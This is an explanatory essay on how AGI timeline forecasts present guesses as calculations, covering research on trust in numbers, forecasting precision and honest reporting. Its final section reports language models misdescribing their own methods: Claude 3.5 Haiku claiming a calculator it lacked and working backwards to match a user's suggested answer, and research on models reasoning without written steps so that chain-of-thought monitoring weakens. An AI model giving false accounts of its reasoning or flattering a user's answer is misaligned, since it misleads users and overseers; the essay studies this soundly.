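The second premise is well supported, since Cotra chose the weights of her biological anchors by opinion and Kokotajlo chose all three inputs to the uplift formula by judgement. But the conclusion also assumes that readers' extra trust is greater than the calculation's improvement to the estimate justifies. MacGregor and Armstrong found that breaking a very large quantity into parts and estimating each one often improves a guess, and when it does, readers are right to trust the result somewhat more.

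The first premise is a psychological claim that experiments can test. Kimmo Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, suspected that people in his new field were too much in awe of mathematics. For *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012), he recruited 200 American adults who reported having a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. Each read two real abstracts, one about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait and one about how a criminal record affects job seekers, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. Eriksson had added a sentence to one of the two, chosen at random, with an equation for a mathematical model of "sequential effects". He had taken the sentence from a paper on reaction times, and it made no sense in either abstract.

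| Field of degree | Participants | Extra points for the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than a hundred research reports as among those who had read between ten and a hundred.

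The effect is small, though. With 200 participants, the true average could be anywhere from about 2 to 8 points out of 100, and the result for scientists does not rule out a slight effect on them too. Eriksson did not test whether training in mathematics protected them. He cites a similar 2008 finding that irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychology more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists. That experiment supports the general idea, but it used no mathematics and so doesn't replicate his. Eriksson's participants also rated the quality of research, not whether they believed its conclusion, and a reader can think better of a forecast because it has equations without accepting its date.

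Intelligence officials also worry that a percentage makes a judgement look more scientific than it is. In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council said it used words because numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this concern in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. National security officials and members of the public read about imaginary decisions, such as whether to attempt a hostage rescue. In one version, some participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected site, and others read that the chance was 65%.

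Seeing percentages made some groups more cautious, whereas an illusion of rigour should have made them readier to act and less interested in waiting for more information. Among 199 officials who considered this version of the rescue, average support for going ahead was 5.3 out of 7 with words and 4.5 with numbers, and support for waiting rose from 3.1 to 4.1. Another 208 officials showed no clear change in their support for action, and 1,458 members of the public became more cautious.

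This may be because people who read "likely" imagined a chance well above 65%. The numbers would then have lowered their estimate of success without affecting how far they trusted it. In the hostage story, support did drop more for "likely" than for "very likely" or "even chance". The experiment also compared numbers with words, whereas the worry about timelines is about how numbers that look calculated compare with numbers that are openly guesses. A closer test would be to show two groups the same forecast, such as a 35% chance of AGI by 2032, tell one group that it is an expert's opinion and the other that a simulation produced it, and ask how much each would bet on it.

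Some evidence therefore supports the first premise for readers without technical training, who include many officials and journalists. The size of the effect on people who read AGI timelines is unknown.

Friedman and colleagues did find that using percentages made people more overconfident in their own estimates. In their second experiment, participants judged the probability that, for example, Russia's economy had grown in 2014, either by giving a percentage or by choosing from seven phrases. The effect was strongest among those who were already the least accurate. The researchers had suggested beforehand that this might happen because someone who is nearly sure may start from 100% and come down only to 90 or 95%, while "very likely" covers chances as low as 80% in official guidelines. A forecaster who enters 95% into a model may therefore be expressing more confidence than they would have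 in words.

### Harm without gullible readers

Presenting a guess as a calculation can also change what people argue about, even if the mathematics impresses nobody. A sceptic who expects AI progress to stall can express that view in the uplift formula only by choosing an absurdly long doubling time. The sceptic and the forecaster may then argue about whether the doubling time is five months or seven, when they really disagree about whether progress will stall. Much of titotal's dispute with the AI Futures Project was about the properties of one curve.

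Errors also become harder to find. If Lifland had just said that he expected a superhuman coder in August 2027, other people could have compared his date with their own. But his date came from a simulation, and it was affected by a programming mistake that had nothing to do with his opinion and that readers of the article couldn't have noticed.

The most lasting harm may come when other people reuse the number. Suppose an expert gives AGI by 2035 a 60% chance, then builds a model and adjusts it until it also gives 60%. A reader whose own estimate is 20% reasonably treats the expert and the model as separate evidence, and averages all three figures to get 47%. But the model only repeats the expert's opinion, and counting that opinion once gives 40%. The error grows if someone who pools forecasts gives models their own share of the weight, as Epoch AI did, because the tuned model then receives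 weight meant for calculations.

### The argument against using such numbers in policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe this process as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they discuss estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, and argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic of such an estimate.

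A forecaster can reason from past cases, as an insurer does when estimating a driver's risk from similar drivers. Choosing similar cases always takes some judgement, but some researchers think no past case is close enough to extinction by AI. A forecaster can't use animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution to estimate how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

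The forecaster can instead deduce the probability from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts. They have observed thousands of small impacts, can extend the relation between size and frequency to large ones, and can calculate from physics how large an impact must be to cause a catastrophe. AI has no comparable theory. Narayanan and Kapoor mention forecasts that assume AGI needs about as much computation as the brain, and consider those assumptions far shakier than the ones about asteroids.

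Probability estimates based on personal judgement have been called "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at no more than a hundredth of that. The participants had by then spent months trying to persuade one another.

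A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that their estimate for a very unlikely event is reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never gives an estimate below 1%. That forecaster badly overestimates every one-in-a-million risk. Yet the two forecasters' scores differ so little that detecting the difference reliably would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under the Brier score.

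They also point out that a forecaster who allows for errors in a model always ends up with a guess, because no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong. Halstead faced this problem when he lowered his model's estimate from 70% to 60%.

Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion concerns legitimacy as well as accuracy. Unlike someone who offers odds on a horse race, a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and it can't give one if the forecaster has none. Officials may also misinterpret the estimates. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%, which baffled experts. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

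Only part of this applies to timelines. Forecasters of AGI also lack a good set of past cases and a tested theory, as Davidson's four very different classes of past events and Cotra's six anchors show. But the argument about rare events doesn't apply to a 50% chance of AGI by 2031, and forecasters can build a record on related milestones. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones and think they can help with lower-stakes decisions, but object to unclear definitions. They agreed with a 2024 Metaculus forecast that gave a 96% chance of machines matching human intelligence before 2040, but only because the question defined intelligence by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought this definition was too weak to mean much for policy.

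A commenter on their essay replied that uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how the essay can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it. The same applies to AGI dates, since an official who doesn't prepare for AGI before 2035 is also relying on a timeline, much as Lifland argued in reply to titotal. Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain clearly the process and evidence behind each forecast, not to stop publishing, and they think policymakers should ignore surveys that merely add up researchers' answers.

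### In defence of made-up numbers

Avoiding numbers can also mislead readers. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, recall the American plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed among themselves that the exiles had about a 30% chance of overthrowing Fidel Castro, but in their written report they told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's writer thought people would understand this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. He would have learned much more from the 30% figure, labelled as a guess.

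Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) makes the general case for expressing likelihood in percentages. Reaching Pluto by 2050 and reaching the Andromeda galaxy by 2050 are both "very unlikely", but the first would take great luck and the second would take new laws of physics. Percentages express that difference with less confusion than words, which require more and more phrases and agreement on what each one means.

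He rejects the complaint that giving a number implies knowledge its author doesn't have, because a probability doesn't measure knowledge. He compares a fair coin, a coin that may be biased in an unknown direction, and an unknown process with two outcomes that someone has labelled heads and tails without saying which is which. The chance of heads is 50% in each case, although the observer knows a great deal about the fair coin and nothing about the unknown process. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence is behind an estimate can ask that separately.

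This is a good defence of Legg's 50%, but it doesn't help the consultant, who gave a false account of the evidence before anyone asked for one. It also assumes that readers can ask. Most people who come across a timeline see it in a headline or on a slide, long after its author gave it and without the author there to answer questions.

Alexander also defended calculating with guesses in a 2013 essay, *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics*, collected in *Science and Pseudoscience*. A medical example shows how a made-up input can be better than none. Suppose 1% of patients have a certain cancer, and a test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. Of 1,000 patients, 10 have the cancer and 8 of them test positive, along with 99 of the 990 healthy ones. A patient with a positive result therefore has an 8 in 107 chance of having cancer,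 about 7.5%. A doctor who answers by feel might say 80%, because the test detects 80% of cancers. A doctor who can't remember how common the cancer is, guesses 3% and does the arithmetic will get about 20%. That guess is three times the true rate, but the resulting estimate is still much closer to 7.5% than the estimate made by feel.

The formula in the example is certainly right, so any error must come from the guess. A timeline formula could itself be wrong, because coding uplift may not keep doubling at a steady rate, and METR's time horizon may not measure what an AI company needs from its engineers.

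In *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, the pseudonymous blogger dynomight asks when it is worth putting guesses into a formula. A forecaster without a formula thinks hard and makes up some numbers. One who uses a formula also makes up a model to put the numbers into. This makes the forecast harder to argue with, but only because the mathematics makes it less obvious what the made-up numbers mean.

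Dynomight thinks a formula is worth having when people understand the rules that govern a subject but can't follow in their heads how those rules interact, as with the climate. This isn't true of forecasting how many countries will have nuclear weapons in 2105, because a model would have to cover the politics of the whole world, and one mistake could ruin it. For that question, dynomight would trust a talented forecaster who notes that the number has risen by nine in eighty years and adjusts from there.

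The April 2025 simulation that extended METR's trend mostly predicted how fast one line on a graph would rise. dynomight thought this needed little mathematics, and that the mathematics made the forecast look weaker than it was. People found flaws in the equations, but the time horizons of new models kept rising regardless. If dynomight is right, presenting a forecast as a calculation can reduce trust as well as increase it, at least among readers who check the equations.

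dynomight then made a forecast that nobody could mistake for a calculation, by drawing 50 plausible curves by hand over METR's data and counting how many had reached a given horizon by each year. The horizons are for an 80% success rate:

| | Horizon of 1 month | Horizon of 1 year | Horizon of 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves that reach it by 2050 | 94% | 88% | 54% |
| 10th percentile | 2028.7 | 2029.5 | 2029.2 |
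| 50th percentile | 2032.3 | 2034.8 | 2037.7 |
| 90th percentile | 2039.3 | 2041.4 | 2045.0 |

Dynomight is admirably open about the method, labelling the inputs honestly and publishing the curves so that others could change them, but the table is easy to misread. If only 54% of the curves reach ten years by 2050, the date by which half of them have done so must be shortly before 2050, but the table gives a median of 2037.7. The 10th percentile for ten years is also earlier than the one for a single year, though no curve can reach ten years before it reaches one. Both oddities disappear if the percentiles count only the curves that reach the horizon by 2050. A reader who took 2037.7 as the median for all the curves would be about ten years too early, and the decimal would make the figure look especially reliable.

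Those mistakes are visible because dynomight published the percentages beside the dates. Another defence of flawed models, then, is that other people can find their errors or change their inputs, which nobody can do with a hunch. Critics found the errors in the *AI 2027* simulation because its code was public, and Kokotajlo could replace Cotra's inputs with his own because she had shared her spreadsheet.

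The defence is sound but limited. titotal published the critique two months after *AI 2027* came out, and the full reply took another six months, while readers went on using the original dates. The defence also depends on critics who are able and willing to spend weeks on someone else's code. It doesn't cover the consultant's 37%, because critics have nothing to examine there.

### How finely to state a probability

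If judgement can't support fine distinctions, then even an honestly labelled 37% is misleading, because the 7 means nothing. Friedman and colleagues tested this in 2018 on 888,328 forecasts of world events from the Good Judgment Project. They rounded the forecasts and measured how much less accurate they became. With three steps, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83%. The table gives the average increase in the Brier score, where a higher score is worse:

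| Forecasters | Seven steps | Three steps | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 6% | 15% |
| Trained people in teams | 3% | 18% | 49% |
| Superforecasters | 40% | 236% | 562% |

A few questions with very large changes raise the superforecasters' averages, but the median increases were still 10%, 55% and 142%. Replacing subjective probabilities with "likely" or "unlikely" therefore loses information, and the best forecasters lose the most. Education, numerical skill and style of thinking made little difference to how finely people could distinguish probabilities. Practice, an hour of training and working in a team were better predictors.

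Even superforecasters could, on average, reliably distinguish only about 11 levels of probability, each roughly nine percentage points wide. The test was cautious, since it counted a loss of accuracy from rounding only when chance was an unlikely explanation. Alexander cites other research in which the last digit of a superforecaster's estimate, such as the 3 in 23%, did carry information. Rounding ordinary forecasters' estimates to seven levels made them almost no less accurate.

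Rounding also adds more error when a forecast is close to 0% or 100%. Rounding superforecasts to seven levels increased the error by only 2% for forecasts near 50%, but by 86% for those below 14% or above 86%. Changing 1% to 7%, for example, turns a remote possibility into a modest risk.

These forecasts looked 76 days ahead on average, and Friedman and colleagues warn that one can't infer from them how much precision makes sense over several years. Forecasters of AGI have had no outcomes to learn from, so they are unlikely to make finer distinctions than superforecasters do on questions about the next quarter. Rounding to the nearest ten percentage points in the middle of the scale, and more finely near the ends, gives about as much precision as the evidence supports. Halstead's 70% and 60% fit this rule, but the consultant's 37% is too precise.

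### Reporting an estimate honestly

Forecasters could prevent most of these problems by stating in the published estimate where each input comes from and whether it was measured, derived from measurements or judged. Readers would then see at once how much of the result is opinion, and sceptics could dispute specific inputs.

A forecast should give both the model's output and the forecaster's adjustment, as the AI Futures Project's updates do. Halstead published both the 70% from his simulation and his own estimate of 60%. If he had published only the 60%, readers might have taken it for the simulation's output, and he didn't believe the 70%.

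Readers also need to know which inputs matter most. Kwa changed the inputs one at a time and reported that only two of the eight made much difference, so a reader short of time can check those two. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions also test influential AI models, as rigorously as scientists test climate models, and compare the predictions with events as they happen.

The hardest thing to convey about an estimate is how easily new evidence would change it. Alexander's coins show why this matters. Before the first toss, the estimated chance of heads is 50% for both the fair coin and the coin with an unknown bias. After three heads in a row, it is still 50% for the fair coin, but Laplace's rule of succession gives (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%, for the other. Anyone who had to plan around the two initial estimates would want to know which coin each referred to.

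In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposes a way to report the difference. His example is a die with three hidden sides and three visible ones, of which one has a star and two are blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so what he calls the belief in rolling a star is one sixth. At most four sides could have one, so the plausibility is four sixths. The gap between the two is ignorance. Someone who has to name a single probability might say one third, the share of stars among the visible sides, but that number doesn't show the gap.

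Lohn proposes that experts divide their certainty into a part for the event, a part against it and a part for ignorance. An expert who says 25% might mean 0.25 for, 0.75 against and no ignorance, or 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance. The ratio of for to against is the same in both cases. If the event is AGI arriving by 2030, the first answer means the expert has good evidence that it will probably take longer, while the second admits to having hardly any evidence.

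The three parts are guesses too, and readers may trust a figure such as 0.003 too much, just as they may the consultant's 37%. Lohn's suggestion is simpler and more useful. Policymakers who hear a probability should also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen, and how strong it is that it won't. A forecaster can answer each question in a sentence and add what would change the estimate. For example, Sarma and colleagues say that planners who expect AGI late should reconsider if AI completes several-week software projects on its own or automates more than half of AI research.

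The following sentence is invented, but it resembles many real ones:

> A mathematical model has calculated that AGI will arrive in May 2028.

The date is the output of the uplift formula with Kokotajlo's inputs. The sentence names the wrong milestone, turns a median into a certainty, and leaves out both the guesses and the person who made them. An accurate version is longer:

In August 2026 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used a simple formula to estimate when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The formula gave a date around mid-2028, assuming that nobody slows AI development and that the benefit of AI to programmers keeps doubling at a steady rate. He chose all three inputs by judgement, starting from surveys or experiments for two of them. The doubling time matters most, and the surveys behind it cover only seven months at one company.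 A doubling time of ten months instead of five would move the date to early 2030. Kokotajlo's own median, which also draws on other methods, is November 2027.

A newspaper could print that paragraph, but a headline has room for perhaps ten words. "Forecaster expects AI to outdo programmers around 2028" fits. It omits the inputs and the condition, but it attributes the date to a person and names the right milestone.

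## When a language model says it has calculated

People who want to know when AGI will arrive can now ask a chatbot. The answer may give a date together with an account of how the model arrived at it, like this invented example:

> I combined the trend in AI time horizons, the Metaculus forecast and a survey of AI researchers, and calculated a median date of 2032 for AGI.

Chatbots run on language models, which produce text one piece at a time, each piece depending on the text before it. Several quite different processes can lead to a chatbot's claim that it has calculated a probability.

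The model may have run code. Many chatbots can write a short program, run it and use the output, and the user can usually inspect the program. The model may also have written out the arithmetic in its answer, where a reader can check each line with a calculator.

A language model that says it has calculated a figure may instead have recalled it from its training text. The title of Thomas Kwa's article contains the year 2032, so a model trained on that article could repeat the date without calculating anything. Recalled figures also go out of date, so a model that doesn't look up Metaculus's current median may give an old one.

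Finally, the model may have produced "2032" directly, as a likely continuation of the text, and added a method because answers to such questions usually have one. A single answer can mix these processes. For example, the model may run a program correctly on inputs it produced directly.

### Trying to reproduce the answer

The sample answer is not reproducible. It names three inputs but gives no values for them, no weights and no rule for combining them.

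A reader could try to fill the gaps. At the current pace, AI's time horizon reaches a working year in July 2028. Metaculus's median is 2033, and the surveyed researchers' median for machines that outperform people at every task is 2047. The plain average of the three dates is mid-2036. Weights of 60%, 30% and 10% give late 2031, which is close to the model's answer. But so does dropping the survey, using the older and slower time-horizon trend, and averaging the result with Metaculus. Some set of weights will produce any year between 2028 and 2047, so the sentence would have fitted almost any date the model gave. (The three dates are also for different milestones, which the answer doesn't mention.)

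The user can ask the model for its values and weights. If it supplies values and weights that lead to 2032, the user can reproduce the answer and dispute the inputs. This doesn't show that the model used them the first time, because it may have produced them afterwards to fit the date.

### What researchers found inside a model

Language models sometimes describe a method they didn't use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of it from 30 million components called features, many of which respond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. They traced which features contributed to an answer, then suppressed those features in the original model to see whether the answer changed as expected.

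When asked for 36 + 59, the model correctly answered 95. It had run two processes in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used only the last digits and a memorised rule that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together these gave 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a model learns to add and learns to explain addition in separate ways. Its explanations imitate those in its training text, which describe how people add.

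The researchers also gave the model a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it had no way to work out directly. In one version of the problem, the model claimed to have used a calculator, although it didn't have one. The researchers saw no sign of a real calculation and concluded that the model was probably guessing, though their method could have missed one.

In another version, the user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model's next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5, so it divided 4 by 5 and reported a cosine of 0.8. The true value, with the angle in radians, is about 0.76. The model had worked backwards from the user's answer, though its written solution looked like a calculation that confirmed it. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's working changed to reach the new one. When the model instead needed the square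 root of 0.64, a problem it could solve, it reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

A user can easily give a hint of this kind when asking about AGI. If the user writes "I think AGI will arrive in 2030, but what do you calculate?", the model may answer with a doubling time that leads to 2030. The researchers' check works here too, without access to the inside of the model. The user can ask the same question in several new conversations, suggesting 2030 in one, 2045 in another and no date in a third. If the calculated date changes to match the suggestion, the stated trends and surveys did not determine it.

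These experiments show that false accounts occur, but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues studied one model on prompts they chose, and their method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The square root example also shows that a written account can be accurate.

### Calculation without written steps

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. That reasoning may not contain the real calculation, because models increasingly don't need to write one down. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

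In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes. Earlier models had solved only those that take the same students about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the models took.

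Models will probably keep getting better at reasoning without written steps. The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) found that this ability improves as models get better at predicting text, and that some changes to their design also improve it. Further training can also make models better at controlling what their written reasoning shows. The researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through what they write.

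A strong student could calculate Kokotajlo's 21 months from his three inputs in a few minutes, so a current model can probably do it without showing any working. A few years ago, a complicated result with no working suggested that a model had guessed or remembered it. That inference is now much weaker, and visible working never proved that the model had used it to reach the result.

A language model's statement that its estimate is a judgement, not a calculation, is hard to verify even when it is true. If the model ran a program, the record of the program and its output confirms this. No comparable record can confirm that it used judgement instead, because it may have worked through a formula without showing it or recalled the date from an article. The model learned to produce modest descriptions of its method, just as it learned to produce claims of having used a calculator. Training it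 to describe its estimates as judgements more often would make its answers sound more candid but would not make the descriptions more reliable.

### People misreport their reasons too

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected similar evidence about people in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave the position of the stockings as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their judgements by naming a plausible cause, because they can't observe the real one.

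Human forecasters can probably also be wrong about how they reached their estimates. A member of Samotsvety who cites the risk of war over Taiwan may sincerely believe that it lowered their estimate, when an impressive chatbot or a colleague's number had more effect. Kokotajlo may be wrong about why a doubling time of 5 months seemed right to him. But the formula gives May 2028 for anyone who enters a 5, so the calculated part of his forecast doesn't depend on how well he understands his own reasons.

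People seldom misremember whether they used a calculator a minute ago, but Claude 3.5 Haiku got that kind of plain fact wrong. The shoppers, by contrast, were wrong about influences they had no way of noticing. The kind of fact the model got wrong can be settled by checking the chatbot's own records.

A number can be right even when the model's explanation of it is false, as 95 was. Lindsey and colleagues found that the features behind that sum were also active in quite different settings, such as when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Without mentioning any arithmetic, the model added 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, and correctly gave the year of publication as 1995. Comparing many of a model's forecasts with what happened is a better way to judge how far to trust them than studying its explanations.

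### How well language models forecast

ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, makes that comparison. Half of a system's score comes from dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. The other half comes from questions on prediction markets and forecasting platforms, which more often concern one-off events.

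The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reported that superforecasters were still ahead of every model in the autumn of 2025. By July 2026, the institute could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from the superforecasters. If the best system, from Cassi AI, were as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14 to 16%. These results are compatible with equal accuracy but don't prove it. On the market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, which no AI system had done before.

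The comparison is indirect, though, because the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and the AI systems answered different questions later, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that the superforecasters had to answer many questions in very little time, and that AI developers can now prepare for the dataset questions because their sources are public. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some superforecasters add that doing well on many questions depends more on access to data than on judgement, and that with new systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human score by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objections are reasonable.

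The scoring also gives great weight to a few questions. *The copier line* explains that the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions count as much as their 521 dataset questions. Each market question therefore has about nine times the weight of a dataset question. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, was less favourable to AI systems than the July results. It found that they forecast better than the public but worse than the best people.

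ForecastBench's best systems do more than an ordinary chatbot does to answer a question. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters it for relevance, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then examines their reasoning and gives the final probability. A date that a chatbot gives immediately may not be as accurate.

The leaderboard can't show whether running calculations improves forecasts, because entrants may use any tools they like and the systems also differ in their models, searches and methods of combining forecasts. AI systems caught up with superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, before they did so on market questions. Calculation could explain this order, since dataset questions depend heavily on base rates and past data, but so could easier access to the data. A proper test would give one model the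 same questions and information twice, and let it run code in only one of the two attempts.

Running code probably improves estimates of AGI dates only slightly. It prevents arithmetic errors, but errors in guessed inputs, such as the doubling time, matter far more. The program may also contain a mistake, as the *AI 2027* simulation did.

A good score on ForecastBench is some reason to take a model's AGI estimate seriously, but, as with superforecasters, nobody has scored models on a question like this one. A model has probably also learned from many published forecasts, so its estimate is not independent of them.

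### What an accurate self-description would contain

A model can describe its answer accurately only if it treats each figure separately, because the figures may have come from different places:

| Origin of the figure | What the model should report | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| A program it ran | The program, its inputs and its output | Run it again |
| Arithmetic in the answer | Every step | Check it with a calculator |
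| A source it looked up | The source, its date and the milestone it concerns | Open the source |
| Training text | That it hasn't checked the figure, which may be old | Look up the current figure |
| No stated procedure | That it is an estimate, with a range and what would change it | Ask again with different assumptions |

Only the last two rows require trust in the model's account of itself, because a model may be unable to tell a remembered date from one it has just produced. It would be more accurate to write "no calculation shown here produced this number" than "I reached this number by judgement", which describes a process nobody has observed.

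An accurate description of the sample answer might be that the model looked up the Metaculus median and the survey result, used a program to extend the time-horizon trend, and then chose 2032 without a formula for combining the three. If the model did use a formula, it should give the weights.

Changing an assumption can show whether a model's answer depends on the formula. Suppose a model gives May 2028 for Automated Coder and attributes the date to the uplift formula with a doubling time of 5 months. The user can start a new conversation, set the doubling time to 10 months and keep everything else the same. The formula then gives early 2030. If the model still gives 2028, it isn't using the formula it describes.
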